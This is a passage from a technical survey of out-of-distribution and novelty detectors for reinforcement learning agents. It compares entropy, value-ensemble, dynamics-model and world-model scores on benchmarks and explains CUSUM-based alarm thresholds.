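Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Suppose the robot can brake, turn left, turn right or drive on. In a familiar aisle, its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.97, so the entropy is about 0.17 with natural logarithms. In a new aisle, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the entropy is about 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four actions. Any threshold between 0.17 and 1.28 would separate the two aisles.

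The idea assumes that good behaviour is usually not random. If so, training has to lower the policy's entropy in states the agent encounters, but entropy may stay higher in states it never encounters. PEOC needs no extra heads or separate fitting to familiar data, because the policy already outputs the action probabilities used to compute entropy.

To test it, Sedlmeier and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent sees a 64 × 64 colour image and has to reach a coin at the far right while avoiding obstacles and enemies. The researchers trained a policy on four levels for 2.5 million steps and kept it only if its return reached the maximum of 10. The policy then played the same four levels again to produce familiar states, and newly generated levels to produce OOD states. Two thirds of the familiar states were available for fitting rival detectors.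 The remaining third and the OOD states formed a roughly balanced test set of about 20,000 states.

The researchers ran this process 40 times with different levels, and 8 policies passed. For each, they computed the entropy score with both the finished policy and a snapshot saved after the first of its 150 training updates. They compared the entropy scores with those from an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images and scores them by reconstruction error, and from SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, two versions of an outlier detector based on generative adversarial learning.

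| Detector | Median AUC over 8 policies |
|---|---|
| PEOC, snapshot after the first update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| PEOC, trained policy | 0.63 |

The snapshot's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.78, and the trained policy's ranged from 0.52 (close to guessing) to 0.76. Sedlmeier and colleagues call PEOC reliable based on the snapshot's results. That is generous, because an AUC of 0.74 means that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one in about a quarter of pairs.

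Entropy fell during training, as the original hypothesis predicted for familiar states. But detection also depends on the second half of the hypothesis, that entropy stays higher in unfamiliar states. After one update, a policy might have an entropy of 1.30 in familiar states and 1.35 in new ones, a small gap but enough to rank them correctly. After training, the entropy might be 0.2 in both familiar states and many new ones, so detection would be worse even though entropy in familiar states had fallen as predicted.

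Sedlmeier and colleagues conjecture that the network's image-processing layers first learn general features of the environment, which happen to distinguish familiar from new levels. Later training concentrates on features that help the agent reach the coin, which may be less useful for detection. They did not test this explanation.

The snapshot also weakens the method's main appeal. Developers would have to store an early version of the network and run it alongside the finished one. The early version's score reflects what the agent had learned after less than 1% of its training, so it doesn't measure the deployed policy's uncertainty.

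### When the score is misleading

Like the members of any ensemble, UBOOD's heads can agree on a wrong value. PEOC has a similar weakness because a policy may give a harmful action a probability of 0.97 in an unfamiliar state.

A policy can also have high entropy in a familiar situation if several actions are equally good. If the robot can pass a pillar on either side with the same return, a policy that chooses each side half the time is optimal. Its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, even after thousands of passes. If the robot then meets a greasy image and chooses to drive on with probability 0.97, its entropy is only about 0.17, so PEOC would rank the pillar as less familiar than the greasy image. Some training methods make this error more likely because they reward the policy for randomness to encourage exploration. UBOOD avoids it because its heads can all estimate the same return for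 left and right.

Both studies tested only discrete actions, such as the four in the gridworld. A robot that can turn its steering to any angle has infinitely many actions, so it can't compute Q for each and take the largest. It can still use an actor-critic method, in which the actor picks an angle and several critics estimate Q for that angle, so the variance formula still applies. Entropy is harder to use. If the policy draws its steering angle from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²), which doesn't depend on the average angle. If σ is the same in every state, every state therefore gets the same score.

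### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* presents UARL, a method that uses the variance of several critics for agents with continuous actions. In one test, the researchers changed the mass of a simulated four-legged body. They widened the familiar range to five and then ten times the original mass, and checked at each stage whether the critics disagreed more outside the range than inside it. Two earlier methods with several critics, PBRL and RORL, failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar dynamics. EDAC and DARL, which aim at better uncertainty estimates, separated them at only some stages, while UARL did so consistently.

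These results suggest that having several critics is not enough. UARL forces them to disagree by training them on a second set of data from a deliberately perturbed simulation. On ordinary data, each critic learns to match its target value, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. On perturbed data, an extra term in the training loss penalises a critic for matching that target:

penalty = exp(−(Q − target)² / 2δ²)

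The penalty is 1 if a critic's estimate matches the target exactly and close to zero if it is far away, so training pushes the estimates away from the target. They can differ from it in different directions and by different amounts, which raises the variance among the critics. The drawback is that developers have to choose the perturbations. Unlike UBOOD, which learns only from familiar data, UARL receives examples of the type of change it should detect, and it varies only one property at a time, such as mass or friction. Its success with heavier bodies is therefore weaker evidence that it can detect changes nobody anticipated.

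The paper also argues theoretically that any change in the dynamics changes the correct Q-function, and that the critics' variance will reliably detect this. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the variance of frozen critics, like UBOOD's score, stays the same until the change affects their inputs.

The researchers also used the variance to decide whether a policy was ready for a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. They recorded ten runs of the robot under a safe default policy, then measured the variance of new policies on these recordings. They rejected a policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body because its variance exceeded the threshold. After they widened the range to 3 kg and trained the policy further, the variance fell below the threshold. The robot then carried 3 kg on concrete, carpet and terrazzo, walking for 60 seconds at a time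 without failing. This result supports approving the second policy, but it is weaker evidence for rejecting the first, which had walked stably in simulation and might also have worked on the real robot. The test also used recorded data to judge a policy before deployment, which is easier than raising an alarm while the robot is moving.

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, tested whether agents could use uncertainty to refuse tasks they could not do. The agents learned from recordings of an expert that opened coloured doors but systematically failed at some, for example those on the north wall. At the start of each episode, an agent could reject a fixed number of door colours, and then had to open a door of one of the remaining colours. Most combinations of task and layout appeared in the recordings, so the agent had to estimate whether its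 planned actions would later take it beyond what was recorded, not just whether its starting state was new.

The number of ensemble members made a large difference. These are the average returns on the smallest and largest grids. Every method except the first rejected the tasks with the highest uncertainty.

| Method | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
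| Ensemble of 3, with random priors | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15, with random priors | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35, with random priors | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU, the paper's own method | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU achieves this without training an ensemble. It starts with a fixed random network g and invents rewards for which g is, by construction, the correct value function:

r(s, a) = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

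Here a′ is the action that the policy would take in the next state s′. A second network u then learns the values from these rewards in the usual way. Since the correct answer is known everywhere, the squared error (u − g)² can serve as the uncertainty score. If u has learned a step correctly, u(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ u(s′, a′), and substituting the invented reward gives

u(s, a) − g(s, a) = γ [u(s′, a′) − g(s′, a′)]

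An error therefore travels backwards along the planned route. If the robot plans to enter an unrecorded aisle where the error is 10, then with γ = 0.9 the error is 9 one step earlier and 8.1 two steps earlier, so the score rises before the robot reaches the aisle. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-functions.

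UVU and the ensembles it was compared with also take a task description as input, so their uncertainty can depend on the goal, unlike that of a frozen Q-network without this input. However, the experiment tested gaps in the agents' data, not changes in the world.

Nobody has yet compared these scores with other detectors on equal terms. Mittag and colleagues left the agent's Q-values and policy entropy out of both OOD-RL-Bench, which had eight detectors, and their later comparison of fifteen detectors in six environments. The most similar detector they tested measured disagreement between models that predict the next state. Its average AUC was 0.864, lower than the 0.917 of a detector that compares such predictions with what actually happens.

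That study also found a problem that could affect tests like UBOOD's. Even in clean episodes, eight of the fifteen detectors gave systematically different scores before and after the point where an anomaly would have started, because scores drift as an episode progresses. UBOOD's evaluation pooled samples from whole episodes. If an agent takes longer to finish in a changed environment, more of its OOD samples come from late in an episode, and a score that rises with time would seem to detect novelty better than it does. Mittag and colleagues avoid this by comparing each score with one from a clean episode at the same time step. UBOOD and PEOC have not yet been tested this way.

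## Detecting novelty from wrong predictions of the next state

If the warehouse robot's sensors don't detect ice, UBOOD and PEOC can react only after the slide has changed what the robot observes. A detector with a dynamics model can react sooner. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, and one step later measures how wrong the prediction was. It can raise an alarm one step after the ice takes effect, but never before the ice takes effect.

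PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model that Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, detects novelty from errors in its predictions of the next state. Learned dynamics models predict poorly over long stretches because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so errors build up. But they can be very accurate over a single step, which is enough for a detector that judges one transition at a time.

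### How PEDM computes its score

1. Developers run the trained policy in the familiar environment and record every transition (s, a, s′). Haider and colleagues recorded 50 episodes per task, trained the model on 90% of the data and kept the rest for setting the threshold.
2. They train an ensemble of five networks on different random resamples of the training data. For every coordinate of the next state, a network outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².
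3. During deployment, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network's distribution, or 1,000 in all.
4. Once the agent has acted, the detector computes the squared error between each draw and the actual next state, averaged over the coordinates.
5. The smallest of the 1,000 errors is the anomaly score. If it reaches the threshold, the detector classifies the transition as OOD.

The networks learn their variances through the training loss, the negative log-likelihood of the recorded next state. For one coordinate, leaving out a constant, it is

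loss = ½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)² / 2σ²

Suppose a network's prediction is off by 0.1. If σ is also 0.1, the loss is about −1.8. The loss rises to 0.005 if σ is 1, which greatly overstates the error, and to about 45 if σ is 0.01, which greatly understates it. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical size of the errors. The variances represent aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the five networks represent epistemic uncertainty.

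In a simplified example, the state has one coordinate, the robot's speed in metres per second after one step of braking, and there are three draws instead of 1,000: 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. On a dry floor the actual speed is 1.0, so the squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.01. On ice the robot hardly slows and its speed is 2.0, so the squared errors are 1.21, 0.64 and 0.25, and the score is 0.25, which is 25 times as high. The variance of the three draws is 0.06 on both floors, because the networks received the same state and action both times.

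Haider and colleagues take the smallest error because one correct prediction should be enough to make a transition familiar. They also tried the mean, median and largest error, and the smallest worked best in every scenario. On the damp ramp described earlier, where the robot stops after either 0.4 or 0.8 metres, a well-trained network would predict a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Some draws would land very close to each result, so the score would be near zero in both cases. PEDM would treat a ramp the robot knows well as familiar, even though nobody can predict where the robot will stop.

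However, this method can miss a change when outcomes are already unpredictable. If the ramp freezes and the robot slides 1.0 metre, that distance is only two standard deviations from the mean. About 23 of the 1,000 draws would be even larger, so one of them would probably be very close to 1.0 and the score would stay near zero. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that with enough draws the smallest error would approach zero even for unfamiliar transitions. They didn't observe this with 200 draws per network, but their tasks had 5 to 23 state coordinates, and a random draw is much less likely to match 20 coordinates at once than to match one.

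### Severe disturbances, minor disturbances and a misleading cart

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In CartPole a cart balances a pole, in HalfCheetah a two-legged body runs, and in Pusher and Reacher a robot arm pushes an object or reaches for a target. They disturbed each task in five ways: multiplying the mass of every body part, multiplying the actions, adding a constant to the actions, adding random noise to them, or applying a constant outside force. Each disturbance began at a random time and lasted until the end of the episode. Transitions before that time counted as familiar and later ones as OOD. Each result covers 100 episodes. They chose the severe settings to visibly affect the policy without ruining it.

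These are average AUCs for the severe disturbances.

| Detector | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours, with actions and next states | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Nearest neighbours, states only | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network, with actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
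| Single normal distribution | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

For minor disturbances, PEDM's AUCs were 0.55, 0.53, 0.58 and 0.47, in the same order of tasks, so it did about as well as guessing. For severe ones, it was the best or joint best detector on every task. However, a nearest-neighbour search through recorded transitions, which uses no neural network, matched it on HalfCheetah and came within 0.04 on Pusher. A developer whose agent has a low-dimensional state could reasonably try this search first.

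The methods that rely on the density of the training data failed on CartPole. At the start of each episode, the cart moves briefly, then settles into a stable position and stays there. These opening moves occur in every episode, but they make up so little of the data that a density method gives them high scores. The policy also corrects disturbances so well that the cart stays near its usual position, where scores are low. Familiar steps can therefore score higher than disturbed ones. Under minor disturbances, the single normal distribution had an AUC of 0.27, which means that when a familiar step was paired with a disturbed one, the familiar step scored higher nearly three quarters of the time.

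PEDM avoids this because it checks what each action does. If a force pushes the pole to one side and the policy pushes back, the cart may hardly move, but the policy's push has had an unusual result. The design of the test partly explains the density methods' failure. If the researchers had compared each score with a clean one from the same time step, as Mittag and colleagues do in OOD-RL-Bench, the opening moves would not have lowered these methods' AUCs, which would probably have been close to 0.5. The methods still could not have detected a disturbance that leaves the cart where it usually is.

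The strength of a disturbance affected detection more than the split into minor and severe suggests. When Haider and colleagues gradually increased the force on the Reacher arm, PEDM's AUC rose steeply while the policy's reward had fallen only slightly. In that case, at least, the detector could identify a disturbance before it greatly reduced the policy's reward.

### What the next state adds

The five networks can produce other anomaly scores besides the smallest error. Haider and colleagues compared four scores from the same networks, so the differences in AUC come from the score alone. The table again gives AUCs for severe disturbances.

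| Anomaly score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest error among the draws | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Predicted probability density at the actual next state | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Predicted probability of a result at least as extreme | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Variance of the draws | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The two scores based on exact probabilities fell furthest behind on HalfCheetah, which has the most state coordinates. In high dimensions, very small errors can distort a probability estimate. If a network gives one coordinate a standard deviation of 0.001 and the prediction is off by 0.01, that coordinate alone lowers the log density by 50, even though an error that size may be harmless. The smallest error depends on actual distances, so small errors distort it less.

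The variance did worst because it is the only score of the four that ignores the actual next state. It was no better than guessing on CartPole, where the policy keeps the cart in familiar states. Haider and colleagues suggest a further reason, that the networks often make similar, confident and wrong predictions in anomalous states.

UBOOD's score has the same gap, so a value-function ensemble would probably miss the CartPole disturbances too. Haider and colleagues left UBOOD out of their comparison because it requires discrete actions and all four tasks have continuous ones, so the figure of 0.49 doesn't measure this. Value estimates also depend on the distant future, so they can disagree in a state where the next step is easy to predict. None of the five disturbances put the agent in a rarely visited part of an unchanged environment, where a value ensemble should be most useful.

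The variance performed well above chance on HalfCheetah and Pusher, so uncertainty does carry some information when a disturbance forces the agent into unusual states. Haider and colleagues computed the variance over all the draws, which mixes the disagreement between networks with the randomness that each network predicts. A score based only on the disagreement might have done better.

### Three thresholds

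Haider and colleagues compared three rules for setting the threshold from familiar data alone, using five held-back episodes per task. The rules set it at the mean score in those episodes, the highest score, or 1.5 times the highest score. These are the resulting F1 scores for severe disturbances.

| Threshold | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
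| Highest score | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 × highest score | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The highest score was the best threshold on every task except HalfCheetah, where it worked poorly. Haider and colleagues attribute this to the length of the episodes. Five HalfCheetah episodes contain 5,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for CartPole and 750 for each of the arms. With more steps, there is a greater chance that one has an exceptionally large error, and that single step sets the threshold. Collecting more familiar data would therefore make the detector less sensitive.

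The mean has the opposite problem of raising false alarms, because many familiar steps score above it. About half the test transitions were OOD, so flagging every transition would again give an F1 of about 0.67. The mean scored lower than that on CartPole, and the other two rules scored lower on HalfCheetah, even though PEDM's AUC was at least 0.93 on both tasks. Haider and colleagues call these rules only a first step and acknowledge that they have considerable shortcomings, especially when there is little data.

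### RIQN and an unresolved comparison

PEDM assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next one. This assumption fails if, for example, the robot's sensors report position but not speed. Danesh and Fern had already proposed a detector with memory, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). Its recurrent layer summarises the observations so far, and the network predicts each feature of the next observation from that summary, without receiving the agent's actions.

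A quantile network takes a number between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the value that the feature should fall below with that probability. An input of 0.5 gives the median. Random inputs give random draws from the predicted distribution, which can have any shape. On the damp ramp, RIQN could predict either 0.4 or 0.8 metres and nothing in between, whereas one of PEDM's normal distributions would also assign probability to the values in between.

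Danesh and Fern trained ensembles of five models and took eight draws from each. Their anomaly score is the average absolute difference between the draws and the actual observation. In the braking example, draws of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 would give a score of about 0.27 on the dry floor and 0.80 on ice. Because the score is an average, ordinary randomness raises it. On the ramp, even perfect draws would be wrong by 0.4 metres about half the time, so the score would be about 0.2 at every familiar stop.

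RIQN can also predict further ahead by feeding its own predictions back in as input. Danesh and Fern tried horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps. Longer horizons helped detect slow sensor drift, which barely affects any single step, but they made a sudden sensor shutdown harder to detect. Longer horizons also delay every alarm by at least the length of the horizon.

To test this, Danesh and Fern built a benchmark from seven simulated environments, with 10,000 normal trajectories for each environment and 1,000 anomalous trajectories for each type of anomaly. Four types affected the sensors: random noise, shutdown, miscalibration and drift. Four others affected the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and altered physical parts. The researchers avoided anomalies that made the agent fall or crash almost at once, because these are trivial to detect and leave no time to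 prevent harm.

With a horizon of one step, RIQN's average AUC for sensor anomalies was about 0.98 or higher in six environments and 0.74 in the seventh. For dynamics anomalies, it was between 0.78 and 0.87. Memory seemed to help. In one environment, the recurrent version had an average AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a version that received a fixed window of past observations instead. But RIQN raised false alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too high for practical use. They think a solution will probably require a fundamentally different approach.

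Haider and colleagues later ran PEDM on the benchmark's four sensor anomalies and compared its AUCs with figures from the RIQN publication.

| Environment | PEDM | RIQN, as quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| CartPole | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| LunarLander | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Ant | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Walker2D | 0.89 | 0.92 |

PEDM scored higher than RIQN in three environments and lower in four, mostly by small margins. However, Haider and colleagues could not reproduce RIQN's published results, so they couldn't compare the two detectors on the same trajectories. The RIQN figures they quoted also differ from the averages for sensor anomalies in Danesh and Fern's paper. Against those averages, PEDM would have scored higher only on Walker2D and tied on Acrobot. In Haider and colleagues' own four tasks, RIQN's AUC for severe disturbances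 was between 0.42 and 0.67, far below PEDM's. The evidence therefore favours PEDM for disturbances to actions and forces, but it's unclear which detector is better at finding sensor faults.

### Changes that barely show in a single step

PEDM ranked first among the detectors on Mittag and colleagues' simulated moon landing, with an average AUC of 0.874, but its AUC varied widely with the type of change. It was 0.927 when the researchers amplified every change in the lander's state, which imitates a different mass or engine power, and 0.869 when they increased the amplification gradually over 200 steps. It fell to 0.697 when observations were delayed, and to 0.636 when the amplification applied only while the main engine was firing. No other detector did better on any of these four tests.

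A delayed observation is hard to detect because every recorded state is genuine. The detector receives the current action with a state from up to ten steps earlier. If the robot has been driving straight ahead for the past second, the current action is the same as the earlier one, so the prediction is correct. The delay is detectable only when the action has changed since the earlier state.

The score of 0.636 partly reflects the benchmark's labels, which count every step after the onset as anomalous. Suppose the main engine fires on 30% of those steps and the detector identifies all of them perfectly, but the other 70% look normal. The AUC would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A detector that responded correctly every time the fault was active would thus seem barely better than chance, even though it might be adequate for an operator.

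*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adds that detectors based on prediction error cannot capture correlations across several time steps, so they can miss disturbances whose pattern shows only over time. However, *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2024) reports that a detector based on the transition function picked up subtle changes in dynamics with few false alarms in a preliminary evaluation in the driving simulator CARLA.

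### World models and surprise

PEDM compares lists of numbers such as positions and speeds. If the robot has only a camera, the next state is an image, and it is hard to tell from errors in thousands of pixels whether anything important has changed. Some agents already have a better tool, a world model, which compresses each image into a short internal description and learns how these descriptions change over time. The agent uses this model to practise in imagined episodes.

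Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues turn such a model into a detector in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (first released in 2023; the version described here was published in 2025). They use DreamerV2, whose world model summarises past observations and actions as a history h. The model predicts a distribution over the current description z from h alone, then computes a second distribution from h and the current image x. The KL divergence between the two measures surprise, because it shows how much the image has changed the prediction.

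Surprise alone would still need a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues derive one from the same model by also running it with an empty history h₀. They raise an alarm whenever this inequality fails:

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

The left side is the surprise. The right side is the error of a blind guess, made with neither history nor image, minus the error of a guess from the image alone, so it measures how much the image alone improves on a blind guess. In a familiar aisle, the surprise might be 0.5, the blind guess might be off by 6 and the guess from the image by 2. Since 0.5 is less than 6 − 2 = 4, the detector raises no alarm. If a shelf has collapsed, the history is misleading and the model interprets the image poorly. The surprise might then rise to 9, with the blind guess off by 7 and the guess from the image by 5. Since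 9 is more than 7 − 5 = 2, the detector raises an alarm. If the image makes the guess worse than a blind one, the right side is negative, and the detector always raises an alarm because the surprise can't be negative.

This rule has no threshold for developers to tune. Zollicoffer and colleagues consider this essential because tuning requires some idea of which changes to expect. But without a threshold, developers can't make the detector stricter or more lenient depending on how harmful a false alarm would be.

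They tested it on images from a gridworld, four Atari games and four simulated bodies, with 300 episodes for each change. Its false alarm rate was at most 1% in every environment. RIQN's averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the simulated bodies, even though the researchers tuned its settings for each environment. The surprise score had an AUC above 0.94 on ten of the twelve Atari changes. It had a higher AUC than RIQN on 17 of the 24 changes to the simulated bodies, but RIQN was better at detecting slight noise on all four bodies. RIQN also sometimes raised its first alarm sooner, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because a detector that often raises false alarms will soon raise one after any change, even if it hasn't detected the change.

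The comparison with RIQN is also somewhat unfair, since Danesh and Fern had used it on observations of only 4 to 28 numbers. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test PEDM. Even a false alarm rate of 1% could mean a false alarm every ten seconds, on average, for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

The world model also missed some changes. When the researchers altered the damping of a four-legged body, the AUC was about 0.51 and the average delay was around 100 steps. In one altered version of the game Boxing, the AUC was 0.71 and the delay was 53 steps. The method's performance depends on the type of world model. With a transformer-based model, the AUC for one change to the game Freeway fell from 0.985 to 0.681. Diffusion models that generate images directly don't provide the internal distributions that the rule needs, so the researchers had to compare predicted images and set a threshold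 by hand.

Another experiment shows how much a world model depends on the agent's usual behavior. In a gridworld with a door, the agent always learned to travel from left to right, so it had no reason to look at the back of the door. Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal and counted only contact with this fake goal as novel. The detector often raised an alarm at the view through the open door instead, and its accuracy was 0.49. When they trained the agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91. The alarms at the door would be correct, however, under Prashant and colleagues' definition of OOD, which includes rarely visited states.

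### Predicting backwards as well as forwards

A large prediction error has two possible explanations. The world may have changed, or the situation may simply be hard to predict. Action-conditioned transition irreversibility (ACTI), which Mittag and colleagues proposed in 2026, tries to separate the two with a pair of models. The forward model predicts how the state will change, given s and a. The reverse model starts from s′ and a and predicts the change that leads back to s. Both turn their errors into probability densities, q_f and q_r, and the detector takes the difference of their logarithms:

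i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

If a transition is equally hard to predict in both directions, the two terms should roughly cancel. The idea comes from statistical physics, where researchers compare the probability of a process with that of its time reversal, though Mittag and colleagues don't claim to measure a physical quantity.

An anomaly can push i up or down, so the detector measures how many standard deviations i is from its average at the same time step in clean episodes. For example, if that average is 2.0 at step 300 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a value of −1.0 is 6 standard deviations away. The final score is the average of these distances over the last 20 steps. If the previous 19 distances were each 0.8, a single distance of 6 would raise the score only to 1.06, but 20 consecutive distances of 6 would raise it to 6.

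In the fifteen-detector comparison, which used ten trained policies per environment, ACTI had the highest average AUC, 0.958, ahead of PEDM's 0.917. Its lead was largest for the weakest anomalies, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827. ACTI was also faster, taking about 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, compared with 222 for PEDM.

The reverse model was probably not the reason. Mittag and colleagues also tested a version with only the forward model and the same calibration and averaging. Its AUC was 0.002 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also raised its alarms about two steps sooner and did slightly better on AUPRC, a measure based on precision and recall. The researchers therefore recommend the forward-only detector over their original idea. They suggest that comparing each score with its usual value at the same time step may already correct for transitions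 that are hard to predict.

Most of the improvement came from simpler components. For anomalies of medium strength, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single ones raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 but added about four steps of delay. Calibrating each time step separately added 0.009 to the AUC. PEDM had neither component in the comparison. Its overall deficit of 0.041 is about as large as the gain from averaging, so PEDM might have caught up if its scores had been averaged the same way, but the researchers didn't test this.

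Giving the models the agent's actions raised the AUC by only 0.010, which is surprising because Haider and colleagues attribute PEDM's success on CartPole largely to its use of actions. Mittag and colleagues point out that their policies were mostly deterministic. If the policy always chooses the same action in a given state, the state already implies the action, so a model that receives only the state can learn to predict the result. PEDM may therefore differ from the density methods more in comparing a prediction with an actual result than in using the action. Actions should help more when the agent chooses at random among several options.

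The choice of anomalies limits all of these conclusions. Only four types met the researchers' conditions in every environment: sensor noise, missing sensor readings, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator. The first three altered the recorded observations after the episode ended, so the agent never reacted to them. Direct changes to the dynamics met the conditions in only some environments. On LunarLander, ACTI's AUC for such a change was 0.805 and PEDM's was 0.790. When the change was gradual, ACTI's was 0.724 and PEDM's was 0.729. ACTI's clear lead in the main comparison doesn't extend to these tests, which most resemble the ice on the warehouse floor.

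A transition model may also give no alarm when an agent enters a region that it has never visited but where every step is easy to predict, such as an unused aisle with an ordinary dry floor. Mittag and colleagues tried to cover this case by adding a second score, the distance of the current state and action from those in the training data. The second score did not improve AUC and delayed alarms by almost five steps. But none of their anomalies was designed to take the agent into an unvisited part of an unchanged world, so the score had little chance to help.

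## Setting the alarm and combining evidence over time

A detector that compares each step's score with a threshold can be wrong at any step. If each familiar step has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To bring that down to 5%, the warehouse robot's developers would have to lower the rate per step to about one in 3,900. A threshold that strict would miss many changes that raise each score only slightly.

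Successive scores are rarely independent, because the robot's situation changes little from one step to the next. Suppose each score lasts for 20 steps, so 200 steps contain ten independent scores. The chance of at least one false alarm falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The expected number of false alarms is still two, because they now come in runs of 20. Dependence can also raise the chance. If a familiar routine produces one extreme score in every 100 steps, any 200 steps will contain a false alarm. Whatever the dependence, the chance can't exceed the number of steps times the rate per step, so 200 steps at 0.025% each have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

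UBOOD's threshold (the mean score plus one standard deviation) and PEDM's (the highest clean score) both apply to one step at a time. A method that adds up evidence over several steps can detect smaller changes without raising more false alarms.

### The cumulative sum test

The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It first converts each anomaly score to z(t), the number of standard deviations above the average score in familiar conditions. It then updates a running total:

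C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

The total starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a level h. Subtracting the slack k at every step stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. Resetting the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero prevents a long familiar period from producing a large negative total, which would delay a later alarm.

Let k = 0.5 and h = 5. In familiar conditions the average z is 0, so the total tends to fall back to zero. If worn tyres raise the average z to 1, the total grows by about 0.5 per step and should reach 5 after roughly ten steps. Here is an invented run that starts with a total of zero when the tyres begin to slip.

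| Step after the change | z(t) | C(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 5.2 (alarm) |

None of these scores is unusual by itself. The highest is 2.1 standard deviations above average, and about one familiar step in 56 would score higher than that if scores were normally distributed.

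The best value of k depends on the size of the change. For normally distributed scores, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a mean of δ and a mean of 0 is

δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

Adding z − δ/2 at each step therefore accumulates the evidence for a shift of size δ. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, calls k = δ/2 optimal because it detects that shift soonest, on average, for a given time between false alarms.

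Tables from the statistics software company SAS give the average waiting times before an alarm for CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. For a threshold on single steps, the average wait is 1 divided by the chance of an alarm at each step, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains. A threshold of 3.07 standard deviations has the same average time between false alarms as this CUSUM, so the two can be compared directly.

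| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, average steps to alarm | One-step threshold, average steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 931 | 931 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 196 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 52 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about five times as fast as the one-step threshold, but it is slower for shifts of three or more. It can also miss a brief event. A single z of 4 would trigger the one-step threshold, but it raises the CUSUM total from zero to only 3.5, which is too low to raise an alarm. With the same settings, a two-sided CUSUM, which also detects unusually low scores, has a false alarm every 465 steps on average.

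These figures assume independent, normally distributed scores. Positive dependence between scores tends to make isolated false alarms less likely under a one-step threshold, but it can make CUSUM's false alarms much more frequent. If a familiar corner holds z at 1.5 for five steps, the total rises by 5 and triggers an alarm, although no score came near 3.07. Developers therefore can't rely on a value of h from a table to give the stated false alarm rate. They have to run CUSUM on complete clean episodes and measure how high the total goes.

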